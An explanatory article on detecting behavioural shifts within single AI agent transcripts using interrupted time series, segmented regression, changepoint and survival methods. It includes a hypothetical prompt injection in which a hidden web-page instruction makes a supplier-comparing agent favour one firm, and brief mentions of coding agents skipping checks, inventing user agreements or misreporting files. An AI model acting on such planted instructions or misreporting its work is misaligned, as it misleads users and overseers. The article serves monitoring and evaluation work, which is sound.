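# Detecting behavioural shifts within a single AI agent transcript: interrupted time series, segmented regression and changepoint detection

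## What does it mean to study one agent transcript as a time series?

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity over time, such as a city's monthly hospital admissions. An AI agent's transcript becomes a time series when someone scores one aspect of the agent's behaviour at every turn, such as how closely it followed its instructions or how readily it agreed with the user. Statisticians have long analysed time series from settings where nobody could run a randomised trial, and their methods address two questions that people who run agents also face. The first is whether a particular event changed the behaviour, and by how much. The second is where the behaviour changed, if the point of change is unknown. Few published studies apply these methods in the strict sense to a single transcript. Most pool many conversations, so conclusions about how the methods apply to one transcript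 are usually inferred from general statistics.

### Agents, turns and transcripts

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web or editing files. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this software a harness and says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. It defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results.

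The unit of time is the turn. In a chat, a turn is a user's message and the reply to it. In a long coding job, where the user may type nothing for an hour, a turn is one step of the agent, such as a command and its result. One turn may take two seconds and the next ten minutes, but the order of turns is certain and matches the order in which the model received the text.

The turns in a transcript are linked by the context, the text that the model receives before it writes. At each turn the harness normally supplies the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), a study of whether models pick up the wording of the people they talk to, gave a model the first five turns of a dialogue and had it write the sixth. The study then compared the sixth turn with all five earlier ones, because the model could draw on both speakers'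 turns and not only the last message. An odd tone or a wrong assumption at turn 5 is therefore still in the input at turn 15, and Anthropic warns that an agent's mistakes can propagate and compound. This shared context also means that scores at neighbouring turns tend to resemble each other, which makes the usual formulas for statistical error unreliable.

### From a transcript to a series, and two different tasks

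Suppose a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores every turn of a 30-turn transcript. The scores form a time series, y₁, y₂, …, y₃₀, which we can plot, fit lines to and search for breaks. Most reports on agents don't do this. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledges that the average pass rates the institute mostly publishes can hide important nuances. A run that failed from its first step and a run that went well for 25 turns and then went wrong each count as one failure.

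An analyst cannot assume that scores in an undisturbed transcript would have stayed level from turn to turn. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured how far users and models converged on each other's word choice at each turn, in eight languages of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Convergence rose over the course of conversations for both Russian speakers and the models they talked to, while in Portuguese both sides diverged. Each value is a mean over many conversations at the same turn position, so it does not describe any single conversation, but the means show that trends can occur and can differ in direction between settings.

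When the time of an event is known, its effect can be studied as an interrupted time series. Suppose an operator's harness inserts a reminder of the original instructions after turn 12, and the operator wants to know whether it helped. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) did much the same at scheduled points in 28-turn conversations. The analyst compares the scores from turn 13 onwards with the scores expected if the earlier trend had continued. The usual tool is segmented regression, which fits separate lines before and after the event and so distinguishes an immediate jump in the score from a change in its trend.

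In the other case, nobody knows the time of the event that may have changed the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent comparing suppliers for a user opens dozens of web pages, and one contains a hidden instruction telling AI systems to favour a certain firm. No one notices the instruction, but some turns later the agent's assessments start to favour that firm. The analyst has the scores and perhaps a suspicion, and must find the turn when the distribution of scores changed, called a changepoint. Even a perfect estimate would give the turn when the behaviour shifted, which may not be the turn when the instruction entered the transcript.

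Campbell and Stanley argued in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, the 1963 text that did most to establish the interrupted time series design in the social sciences, that researchers must name the event before looking at the outcome. Researchers who instead scan the plot for the largest jump, find an event just before it, and test the jump as though its position had been fixed all along risk mistaking chance for a real shift. A 30-turn transcript has 29 places for a jump, and the largest of 29 chance fluctuations will often look impressive. Methods for unknown changepoints exist largely to account for that search.

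### The line nobody observed

In an experiment, researchers change something and observe the effect on something else. In what Campbell and Stanley call a true experiment, they also assign the treatment at random. This can be easy with agents. Researchers can start 200 conversations, toss a coin in each to decide whether to insert the reminder, and compare the two groups, which random assignment has made alike on average. Laboratories should probably use this design when they can.

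A study of a transcript from real use is normally a quasi-experiment, which estimates a causal effect without random assignment. A rule in the harness triggered the reminder at turn 12, the user will not have the same conversation twice, and there is no comparison group. The analyst therefore lacks the counterfactual, meaning the scores that turns 13 to 30 would have had without the reminder. An interrupted time series estimates those scores by projecting the earlier trend forward. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, which covers policies such as smoking bans, describes the counterfactual as the scenario in which the intervention never happened and the existing trend "continues unchanged". The later scores cannot confirm that the trend would have continued, because the reminder may have altered them, and other causes could also have changed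 the trend.

Still, the projection is much better than subtracting the average score before the event from the average after it. For example, an instruction-following score might start at 90 and lose one point per turn as the conversation lengthens. A reminder after turn 10 immediately raises the score by 6 points relative to that trend, and the decline then continues at the same rate. The mean is 85.5 over turns 1 to 10 and 81.5 over turns 11 to 20, so the reminder appears to have lowered the score by 4 points, even though it helped. Without the reminder, the mean would have fallen by 10 points.

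If the score changes steadily by b points per turn, with n turns before the event and m after, the trend alone contributes b(n + m)/2 to the difference in means. Collecting more turns therefore increases the error in a naive comparison of means.

Campbell and Stanley made the same argument with a figure of eight imaginary series, each with eight measurements and an event between the fourth and fifth. In all but one, the score rises by the same amount across the event, but the case for an effect ranges from strong to "totally unjustified", depending on the rest of the series. If equally large shifts also occur at points where nobody intervened, the rise at the event is not evidence of an effect. They rejected a test that compares the pooled observations before the event with those after it because it cannot distinguish such a series from one with a single clean step.

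### Where the design comes from

Campbell and Stanley include the design with one measurement before an event and one after it as a "bad example". One of its faults is maturation, their term for changes that happen whatever the researcher does, such as people growing older, hungrier or more tired between the two measurements. The nearest equivalent in a transcript is probably the lengthening context. Their time-series experiment has several measurements on each side of the event, so a gradual process should also be visible in the earlier intervals. Such a process is therefore a poor explanation for a jump that appears only at the event.

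Campbell and Stanley did not claim to have invented this design. They noted that much of nineteenth-century physics and biology used it, and gave the example of an iron bar that keeps its weight for months, then loses some after a bath in nitric acid. The inference is safe without a control bar because little else could have changed the weight. They also remarked that Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes in dogs would have persuaded fewer people had he done it on a busy street corner instead of in a soundproof laboratory. A transcript seems to fall somewhere between the laboratory and the street corner. A good log records nearly everything that reached the model, which is more than a social scientist can hope for, but the user keeps talking and reacts to each reply.

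Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) describe the design as a particularly strong alternative to randomised designs, and Glass (2022), in *Interrupted Time Series Quasi-Experiments*, writes that it "rivals the true experiment". Campbell and Stanley had earlier been more cautious, arguing that a single experiment of this kind is never conclusive and that researchers should wait for replications in other settings.

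Many present-day applications are in public health. *Discrepancies in reporting of study design and analysis methods* describes the usual procedure there, in which researchers aggregate observations within regular intervals, for example into monthly proportions. A monthly rate for a whole city averages over many people, which cancels much of the individual noise. A turn-level score from a transcript is a single reading of one reply, so its noise is not averaged out in this way.

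Single-case research in psychology, which measures one person repeatedly under changing conditions, is a closer relative in that respect. It is as old as psychology itself. *Citizen Health Science* describes how William James tried to improve memory through memorising verses by Victor Hugo, and *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* quotes the behaviourist B. F. Skinner as saying in 1956 that "we are within reach of a science of the individual". The approach spread from experimental psychology to behaviour analysis and later to medicine, where doctors use it to test a treatment on a single patient.

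Single-case researchers also insist on a proper baseline. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* explains that several measurements before any change show how much the behaviour already varies and whether it is already trending. Single-case researchers are stricter about repetition, however. According to *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement* (2016), professional guidelines recommend demonstrating an effect on at least three occasions to make coincidence an unlikely explanation. A transcript with a single reminder falls short of that because it provides only one baseline phase and one treatment phase.

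An operator could insert three reminders, but the first stays in the context unless the harness removes it, so the agent never quite returns to its earlier state. Psychologists have the same problem with treatments whose effects last after the treatment ends.

### Evidence that behaviour moves

Studying a transcript as a time series is useful only if the agent's behaviour changes over the course of it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) provides good evidence that this happens. The researchers recorded the internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the models played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while they behaved normally. The "Assistant Axis" is the direction from the average activations across roles to the activations during normal behaviour.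 Averaging the activations over a reply and projecting them onto this axis gives one number per turn, which is high when the model is in its usual helpful character and lower as it moves away from it.

Another AI model then played the user. For each of four kinds of conversation, the team wrote five user personas and generated 20 topics per persona, which made 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. In coding and writing conversations, the models moved slightly but stayed within their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they ended far lower. This pattern held for all three models and all three AI systems that played the user, though Gemma also drifted on writing tasks, apparently when users asked for a particular creative voice, and Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations.

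The content of the latest user message predicted much of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis (an R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply (0.10). A falling score may therefore largely reflect user messages that are becoming more intense. This is still drift, but it need not come from a process inside the agent that runs regardless of what the user types. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was at the frontier even at the time, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to current agents.

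The more serious limitation for studying one transcript is that the curves are averages. Anthropic writes in its summary of the work that the therapy and philosophy conversations caused the model to "steadily drift away from the Assistant". That is a fair description of a mean curve, but it may not describe any of the individual conversations. If the score dropped once, abruptly and by the same amount, in each of 100 conversations, and the drops were spread evenly over turns 2 to 15, the average would fall in a straight line even though no conversation drifted. The set of conversations being averaged also changes from turn to turn. Lu and colleagues averaged whichever conversations had reached a given turn and excluded turns reached by fewer than ten, so a late point can rest on far fewer conversations than an early one, and only on those that lasted that long.

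The same study plots a few individual conversations, and not all of them resemble the averages. In one, the opening message tells Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and the score starts far from the Assistant end. It falls further when the user asks about the character's background, climbs when the user asks for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and returns to the normal range after enough of these. The user then asks about getting a fake passport, and Qwen, which had consistently complied with the earlier unethical requests, refuses in half of the reruns.

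## What can be measured at each turn?

Computing the activation score in those plots requires access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a commercial model does not have. That operator has the text, the log of tool calls and sometimes the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The score should be chosen carefully, because later analysis cannot detect a shift that the score does not reflect.

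### Scores from the text and the log

The most flexible score is a rating by a judge model, a second language model that grades each reply against a written rubric. It requires only the text. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a test in which AI-simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities talk to chatbots for up to ten turns. A judge model rates every exchange from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Across 488 ratings by 27 doctors, the judge's ratings correlated with the doctors' at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second doctor, but ratings of a single turn are noisy whether they come from a model or a doctor.

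Judge models seem to agree with human annotators more on simpler questions. *ConvoDrift* (2026), which presents a dataset of conversations whose tone changes, compared a judge model's answers with the majority answer of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for whether the tone had drifted and 0.93 for the direction.

A judge will miss changes that its rubric does not cover, and changes too small to move a reply from one grade to the next. An overall quality rating can hold steady while accuracy falls. Judges may also favour their own output. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that judge models gave their own model's replies lower concern scores than other judges did. If a harness switched an agent to the judge's model at turn 12, the score could improve even though the behaviour had not.

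A classifier is a model trained to output the probability that a text belongs to a category, such as toxic language. It also needs only the text and takes little compute to run, but its categories are fixed. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), which presents a drift detector for coding agents, points out that commercial moderation services cover harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Coding agents more often go wrong by skipping checks or inventing agreements the user never made. Classifier probabilities tend to bunch near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 is twentyfold but barely visible on a plot, so analysts often first convert a probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

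Word counts can be computed without a model. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) counted certain words in the reasons agents gave for abandoning a long wait. Words about duration, such as "already" and "waiting", rose from 1.56 per 100 words in early failures to 3.97 in late ones. They also warn against using the length or complexity of reasoning as a sign of reliability. Among failed runs, 0.43% of the explanations with the fewest reasoning words (such as "because" and "however") contradicted themselves, against 1.89% of those with the most. The correlation was only 0.04, so elaborate reasoning looks like a poor guide to either reliability or unreliability. Word counts also miss any change that doesn't affect vocabulary. For example, an agent that starts to favour one supplier after reading a hidden instruction may use the same words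 as before.

For agents that act, the log of tool calls is closer to the behaviour that matters. In OpenAI's chat completions API, each function call carries an identifier, the function's name and the arguments the model wrote, which may be malformed or include invented parameters (OpenAI, *Create chat completion*). An analyst can therefore measure the number of calls per turn, the share that go to each tool, or the share with invalid arguments. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), for example, tracks the average number of times agents used a self-questioning tool at each step. These measures miss changes in what the agent does with the results, such as when it opens the same files as before but starts to misreport them.

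### Distance from a reference, and who chooses the reference

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Analysts usually measure the distance between two texts as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. An analyst can score an agent by embedding each reply and measuring its distance from a reference, such as the agent's first reply or a set of approved examples. This requires only the text and an embedding model, and many such models are free. But a single distance doesn't show the direction of a change, so replies can change greatly in meaning while staying equally far from the reference.

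The wording of the reference also matters a lot. Wang's detector stores short examples of good and bad conduct and embeds each user prompt. Its score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good examples minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. Wang tested it on 100 prompts, half matching good practice and half inviting known failures, and measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random good prompt scores above a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

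When the examples were maxims ("verify before claiming done"), the AUC was 0.51. Wang rewrote them as first-person sentences about concrete tasks, similar in length and grammar to real prompts, and the AUC rose to 0.79. A larger, multilingual embedding model added only 0.04. But maxims may have been an unusually bad starting point, since a generic list of keywords reached 0.75 with the larger model, compared with 0.84 for the task-like sentences.

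Wang got the best figure, 0.92, after adding examples modelled on test prompts that the detector had got wrong, so it is not a fair estimate of performance on new prompts. Wang reports 0.83 in the abstract for a separate set of prompts from real sessions, but writes in the section on that set that the results will follow later. The detector scores the user's prompts rather than the agent's behaviour. Applied to the agent's replies, the same method would probably remain sensitive to grammar, and an agent that moved from explaining to giving orders could appear to drift. Wang estimates that 80% of false alerts came from notifications that the harness had inserted among the user's prompts, which is a good reason to strip such text before scoring.

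Using the agent's own early behaviour as the reference avoids the need to write examples, but it measures stability rather than fidelity to the intended persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* scored each conversation relative to its first checkpoint, so an agent that starts out wrong and stays wrong in the same way gets a perfect score.

### Scores from inside the model

Projecting activations onto a direction such as the Assistant Axis requires the model's weights or a provider willing to compute the projections. These can reveal a change before it is obvious in the text, but they reduce a lot of information to one number. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie at similar distances from the Assistant, though the demon role led to more harmful replies. A shift from angel to demon might therefore barely change the projection.

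The meaning of a direction can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model and tested it after each turn. The direction still separated answers to basic science questions correctly, but on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, false answers came to score as more "factual" than true ones. An analyst who treats the projection onto such a direction as a fixed measure of honesty could read a late rise as an improvement when the model had become less honest.

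Token entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each token, or fragment of text. The model gives each possible token v a probability Pᵢ(v) at position i, and the entropy is Hᵢ = −Σ Pᵢ(v) log Pᵢ(v). It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if two tokens share it equally. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) averages Hᵢ over each reply and treats a sharp rise from one turn to the next as a sign that the model has lost track of the conversation.

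Outsiders increasingly cannot compute this score. For the OpenAI models they tested, Khalid and colleagues could obtain only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which made the estimates less reliable, especially for short replies. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists token probabilities among the features that the company's newest models do not support. Even with full access, entropy depends heavily on the kind of text. *SMOPD* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn dialogue, notes that low-entropy tokens are often formatting or predictable continuations, and that the scale of entropy varies between tasks and turns. A turn that is mostly a table may therefore have low entropy whatever the agent's state. Entropy may also stay the same when an agent follows an attacker's instruction.

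### One exchange or the whole conversation

SIM-VAIL's turn-level judge reads only one user message and the reply to it. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose this so that a change in the score would reflect the chatbot's behaviour at that turn rather than the repeated rescoring of a growing conversation. However, the judge can miss replies that are harmful only in context. For example, "That sounds like a sensible plan" is harmful if the user said eight turns earlier that the plan was to stop taking medication. The average of a conversation's turn-level scores still correlated at 0.87 with a rating of the whole conversation. This supports using the scores to rank conversations, but is weaker evidence that they can identify the turn at which a conversation went wrong.

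The alternative is to give the judge the whole transcript up to and including the turn being scored. Weilnhammer and colleagues left this to future work, partly because the judge would have to read far more text. For a 30-turn transcript, it would read 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 turns instead of 30. Earlier faults may also affect later scores. After one bad reply at turn 12, a judge may mark down turns 13 to 30 even if each is fine, making a brief lapse look like a lasting shift. In a separate experiment, the same team supplied the preceding conversation but told the judge to score only the final reply. This is probably the best compromise, though the judge may still take earlier faults into account.

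Each value of a rolling or cumulative score includes earlier turns, which blurs abrupt changes. Suppose a score is 80 at turns 1 to 10 and 60 from turn 11 onwards. An average over the latest five turns falls by 4 points per turn from turn 11 and reaches 60 only at turn 15, so the abrupt drop looks like a gradual decline. If the window is centred on each turn instead, the decline begins at turn 9, two turns before the actual drop. An average of all turns so far is worse, because after turn 10 it equals 60 + 200/t at turn t. It is still 70 at turn 20 and never reaches 60. Overlapping windows also make neighbouring values correlated even when the raw scores are independent. Smoothing is fine for a plot, but the analysis should use the raw scores.

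### When the request changes and the agent does not

A score can also change because the user asks for something different. In another SIM-VAIL experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues took each conversation's first reply with a concern score of 7 or more. They had a model rewrite the preceding user message more calmly, then regenerated the chatbot's reply to both versions. With the same chatbot and history, the calmer message led to a much less concerning reply. In a real transcript, a user who calmed down at turn 12 could produce the same improvement as a successful reminder.

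Changes in task difficulty can also look like changes in behaviour. A coding agent that fixes the easy bugs first will pass fewer tests later on, even if it works just as well throughout. The rise in duration words that Bogdanov and colleagues measured may also reflect the agents' circumstances, since agents that gave up late really had been waiting longer.

One remedy is to score the requests too, for difficulty or emotional intensity, and include that score in the regression. Another is to hold the request constant. *SPASM* (2026), a framework for generating dialogues between personas, puts the same fixed questions to the model before every turn, in a separate call with the same standing instructions and conversation history. The answers never enter the conversation, so the measurement does not disturb it. However, they show only how the agent answers a questionnaire at that point, which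 may differ from how it handles the user's actual request. Researchers who generate their own conversations can also shuffle the requests, which is impossible with an existing transcript. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) did this to calibrate its activation-based trait scores, averaging over ten random orders of the user messages so that no single message determined the value at a given turn.

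### Matching the model to the score

The form of the score determines which regression is suitable. These pairings come from general statistics and not from work on transcripts.

| Score | Example | Usual regression | Meaning of a level change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Activation projection, mean entropy | Linear | A jump in the score's own units |
| Binary | Refused or complied | Logistic | A jump in the log-odds of refusing |
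| Count | Tool calls in a turn | Poisson or negative binomial | The expected count multiplies by some factor |
| Ordinal | Judge's grade from 1 to 5 | Cumulative-link | A jump in the log-odds of exceeding any given grade |

Researchers often treat ordinal grades as continuous. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) averages a judge's 1–5 grades over many dialogues, rescales them and fits a straight line over turns, although it describes the grades as ordinal. A line is a reasonable approximation there because an average over many dialogues can take many values. In a single transcript, each turn's grade can take only five values, and a fitted line can easily go above 5. Weilnhammer and colleagues also used linear models, but they repeated their main analysis with ordinal (cumulative-link) models and reached the same conclusions. Their ratings were of whole conversations, so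 this agreement may not hold for individual turns.

### Events that happen only once

Some outcomes, such as an agent's first leak of a password, end the series. Survival analysis models when such an event occurs. Its central quantity is the hazard h(t), the probability that the event happens at turn t given that it has not happened before. The probability of getting past turn t without the event is (1 − h(1))(1 − h(2))…(1 − h(t)). With a constant hazard of 5%, an agent has a 36% chance of completing 20 turns without the event. Transcripts that end without the event are included as "censored" observations, meaning the analyst knows only that the event had not happened by the last turn.

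A single transcript contains at most one first failure, so it cannot show how the hazard changed from turn to turn, and survival studies therefore pool many runs. Bogdanov and colleagues ran 84,540 trajectories of up to 20 steps, based on the marshmallow test from psychology. At each step an agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting for two. The eight models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are all well behind today's best. The team fitted a logistic regression for the hazard with a separate baseline for every step, so they could estimate the effect of each condition without assuming a particular trend over time.

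Roughly one run in six ended early, and about a third of those ended at the first step. The assigned persona mattered most. At any step, the odds of giving in were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child, and 5.6 times as high for agents playing an older person, as for agents playing an adult. Seeing what other agents chose made almost no difference to the failure rate.

The pooled hazard was high at the start and low afterwards, but it could have fallen without any individual agent becoming more patient. Suppose half the agents have a constant hazard of 20% per step and half a constant 2%. The pooled hazard is 11% at step 1 and about 4% at step 11, because most of the agents with the 20% hazard have already left.

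The same kind of selection complicates a result in *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025). The paper analysed 36,951 turns from conversations in which nine models first answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight messages pressing them to change their answer. A large embedding distance between successive user messages sharply raised the hazard of a first inconsistent answer, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The size of this effect changed over turns, which violates an assumption of the Cox model, the standard tool for comparing hazards. Statistical models in which variables stretch or shrink the time to failure predicted better, with an average error score of about 0.18 against 0.34.

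Li and colleagues also report that cumulative distance, the running total of those jumps, was protective, and suggest that models adapt to a shifting conversation. Another possible explanation is that longer-lasting conversations accumulate more distance, and those that have withstood several jumps are likely to be sturdier anyway. The protective association is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of its high-risk group, which had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift.

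## How does segmented regression separate a jump from a change in trend?

For a continuous score and a known event, such as a reminder, segmented regression fits one line before the event and another after it, and estimates the jump and the change in trend separately. The jump, or level change, is the vertical gap between the two lines at the first affected turn. The change in trend, or slope change, is the difference between their slopes.

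### The equation

The standard model is:

yₜ = b₀ + b₁t + b₂Dₜ + b₃Pₜ + eₜ

The score at turn t is yₜ. The line before the event has height b₀ at turn 0, just before the transcript begins, and slope b₁ per turn. Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from the first affected turn onwards, so b₂ is the level change. Pₜ is 0 up to and including the first affected turn, then rises by 1 each turn, so b₃ is the slope change. The slope after the event is b₁ + b₃. The last term, eₜ, is the part of the score at turn t that the lines don't explain.

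The first affected turn is the first one in which the model replies with the event in its input. If the harness inserts a reminder after the reply at turn 20 of a 40-turn transcript, Dₜ becomes 1 at turn 21. Suppose the fitted coefficients are b₀ = 2.0, b₁ = 0.02, b₂ = 1.5 and b₃ = 0.05. Without the reminder, the expected score at turn 30 is 2.0 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.60. Turn 30 is nine turns after turn 21, so the estimated effect there is 1.5 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.95, and the fitted value is 2.60 + 1.95 = 4.55.

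| Turn | Counterfactual | Fitted value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.40 | 2.40 | none |
| 21 | 2.42 | 3.92 | 1.50 |
| 30 | 2.60 | 4.55 | 1.95 |
| 40 | 2.80 | 5.25 | 2.45 |

When the slope changes, the effect varies from turn to turn, and b₂ gives it only for turn 21. The analyst should therefore state the effect at a named turn, or its average over the affected turns, which is 1.975 here. Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues recommend the same comparison of fitted and counterfactual values in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research* (2002). Their example is New Hampshire's cap on prescriptions paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Six months into the cap, patients received 2.8 prescriptions a month against a counterfactual of 5.2, a fall of 46%. A percentage suits prescription counts because they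 have a true zero, but it means little for a judge's grade on a scale from 1 to 10.

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared eₜ. According to the formulas in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, the estimates of b₀ and b₁ then depend only on the scores before the event, so the counterfactual is a forecast from turns 1 to 20.

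That stops being true if the analyst removes terms. Wagner and colleagues describe the common practice of fitting the full model and then deleting terms that are not statistically significant. In the New Hampshire example, this left only a baseline and a level change, and the estimated level change moved from −2.59 to −2.37. The difference was small because the earlier trend was almost flat. In the 40-turn example, a trend of 0.02 per turn might well not be statistically significant. If the analyst deleted both slope terms, the estimate would become the difference between two averages, 2.375, which is 0.4 too high. Wagner and colleagues add that analysts often keep the baseline trend even when it isn't significant, which is better for a short transcript.

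### Where the count starts

Many published analyses start Pₜ at 1 instead of 0. The fitted lines are the same, but b₂ is then the gap between them at turn 20, one turn before the agent saw the reminder, so its value falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.45.

The estimated level change can depend on whether the count of time since the event starts at 0 or 1. In a small series from Shadish and colleagues, the scores rise from 2 to 12 in steps of one before the event, then continue 14, 16, 18 and so on. Shadish and colleagues present this as a change of slope. This matches the regression result if the count starts at 1, with a level change of 0 and a slope change of 1. If the count starts at 0, the slope change is still 1, but the level change is also 1, because the first score after the event is 14 and the old trend would have given 13.

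Schaffer, Dobbins and Pearson (2021), in *Interrupted time series analysis using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models*, studied an Australian rule that abolished refills for the weakest tablets of the antipsychotic quetiapine. They count the first month under the rule as month 1, and estimate a level change of −3,285 dispensings and a slope change of −1,397 per month. As they point out, dispensings therefore fell by 4,682 in the first month, the sum of the two changes. The level change alone leaves out 30% of that fall.

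A third version causes more trouble because it multiplies Dₜ by t itself, so the count never restarts at the event. The coefficient on Dₜ is then the gap between the two lines at turn 0, with the later line extended back to that turn. In the 40-turn example, it would be 1.5 − 0.05 × 21 = 0.45. If the slope change were 0.1, the coefficient would be −0.6, and a reminder that immediately raised the score would seem to have lowered it.

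*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* originally printed this third version and described b₂ as the level change. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) corrected the equation in a corrigendum, saying the original could lead to misinterpretation. *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses* cites about a dozen references in connection with such misreadings. An analyst can avoid the problem by calculating the effect at the first affected turn from the fitted lines, which gives 1.5 under every coding.

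### Effects of other shapes

An effect can take forms other than a change in level or slope. Shadish and colleagues classify effects by form, by whether they last and by whether they start immediately. They also mention changes in variance. If an agent's replies become erratic while its average score holds steady, neither b₂ nor b₃ would reveal the change.

To model another shape, the analyst replaces Dₜ and Pₜ with a variable that follows that shape. The table shows how to code each variable when the effect could first appear at turn 21. The cases in the last column are plausible guesses, because hardly anyone has measured the shape of such effects within single transcripts.

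| Shape | Variable | Possible case |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 from turn 21 onwards | The harness switches to another model |
| Ramp | 1, 2, 3, … from turn 21 | Errors build up after the agent reads a corrupted file |
| Temporary | 1 at turns 21 to 24, otherwise 0 | A notice that the harness deletes after four turns |
| Delayed step | 1 from turn 26 onwards | An instruction about the final report, which the agent starts at turn 26 |
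| Fading | 1, δ, δ², … from turn 21, with δ between 0 and 1 | A single reminder that newer text gradually buries |

The ramp's starting value matters here because the model has no separate level term to absorb the difference. A ramp that starts at 0 fixes the modelled effect at turn 21 at zero.

Wagner and colleagues add a second pair of terms when a change is later reversed. If someone switches the agent to another model at turn 21 and back at turn 31, the second D becomes 1 and the second P starts counting at turn 31, while the first D stays at 1 and the first P keeps counting. The new coefficients measure the change from the middle segment, so the series returns fully to its old level only if the two sets of effects cancel.

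If the effect sets in over several turns, the analyst can leave those turns out or, with enough data, give them their own segment. Wagner and colleagues suggest both for a New Jersey policy under which patients took two or three months to move to substitute drugs. The analyst should exclude a single extreme score only if it has a known cause. In New Hampshire, prescriptions jumped in the month before the cap as patients stocked up, and the researchers excluded that month. Similarly, if a tool timed out on one turn, the analyst should add a variable that is 1 at that turn and 0 elsewhere.

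A long delay before a change weakens the case for an effect, because it leaves room for more rival explanations. Shadish and colleagues describe a study of alcohol warning labels in the United States, where drinking among pregnant women in Detroit began to fall faster about seven months after the law took effect. Some delay made sense, because shops first had to sell their unlabelled stock, and women's awareness of the labels rose after four months. In a transcript, an analyst who is free to choose any delay up to 15 turns can probably find one that fits.

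### What the wrong shape does to the estimates

Suppose a reminder raises the score by 1.5 points at turns 21 to 24, after which the score returns exactly to its old trend, with no noise. An analyst who fits the standard model to all 40 turns gets a level change of 0.99 and a slope change of −0.072 per turn. The line fitted to turns 21 to 40 starts above the old trend because of the four raised scores, then falls relative to it because of the sixteen normal ones. It crosses the old trend between turns 34 and 35 and is 0.39 below it by turn 40. The analyst would conclude that the reminder helped at first and later did harm, although it had no effect from turn 25 onwards.

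Leaving out the slope-change term doesn't help. The model then has one slope for the whole transcript, and the best fit is a permanent rise of 1.02 on top of a baseline that falls by 0.036 per turn, neither of which exists. A delayed effect produces the opposite error. If the score rises by 1.5 at turn 26 and stays there, the standard model gives a level change of 0.32 and a slope change of +0.085, which looks like gradual improvement.

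*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) gives an example of this problem. The study applied the standard model to monthly averages from 638,937 scientific preprints, with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the event. Use of the word "delve" rose sharply and then declined, and its estimated slope change was negative and not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the slope change could miss this well-known shift in scientific vocabulary.

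To address this, they added a second measure. They fitted a line to the months before the event, extended it through 2023 and 2024, and averaged the differences between the observed and projected values. In the four-turn example above, the average excess over turns 21 to 30 is 0.6, which correctly indicates a temporary rise. But the average depends on the window and is only 0.3 over turns 21 to 40, so the analyst should choose the window in advance.

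The shape of the change should also be chosen in advance. The public health tutorial discourages using the outcome data to select it, which carries the same risk as scanning a plot for the largest jump. In its example, a ban on smoking in public places in Italy, the tutorial assumed an immediate level change because earlier evidence suggested that the acute cardiovascular risks of passive smoking disappear quickly. Schaffer and colleagues also prefer to decide in advance, but they allow the analyst to choose among candidate shapes with an information criterion, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra coefficients. They also allow the analyst to use the data to choose a delay within a range set beforehand.

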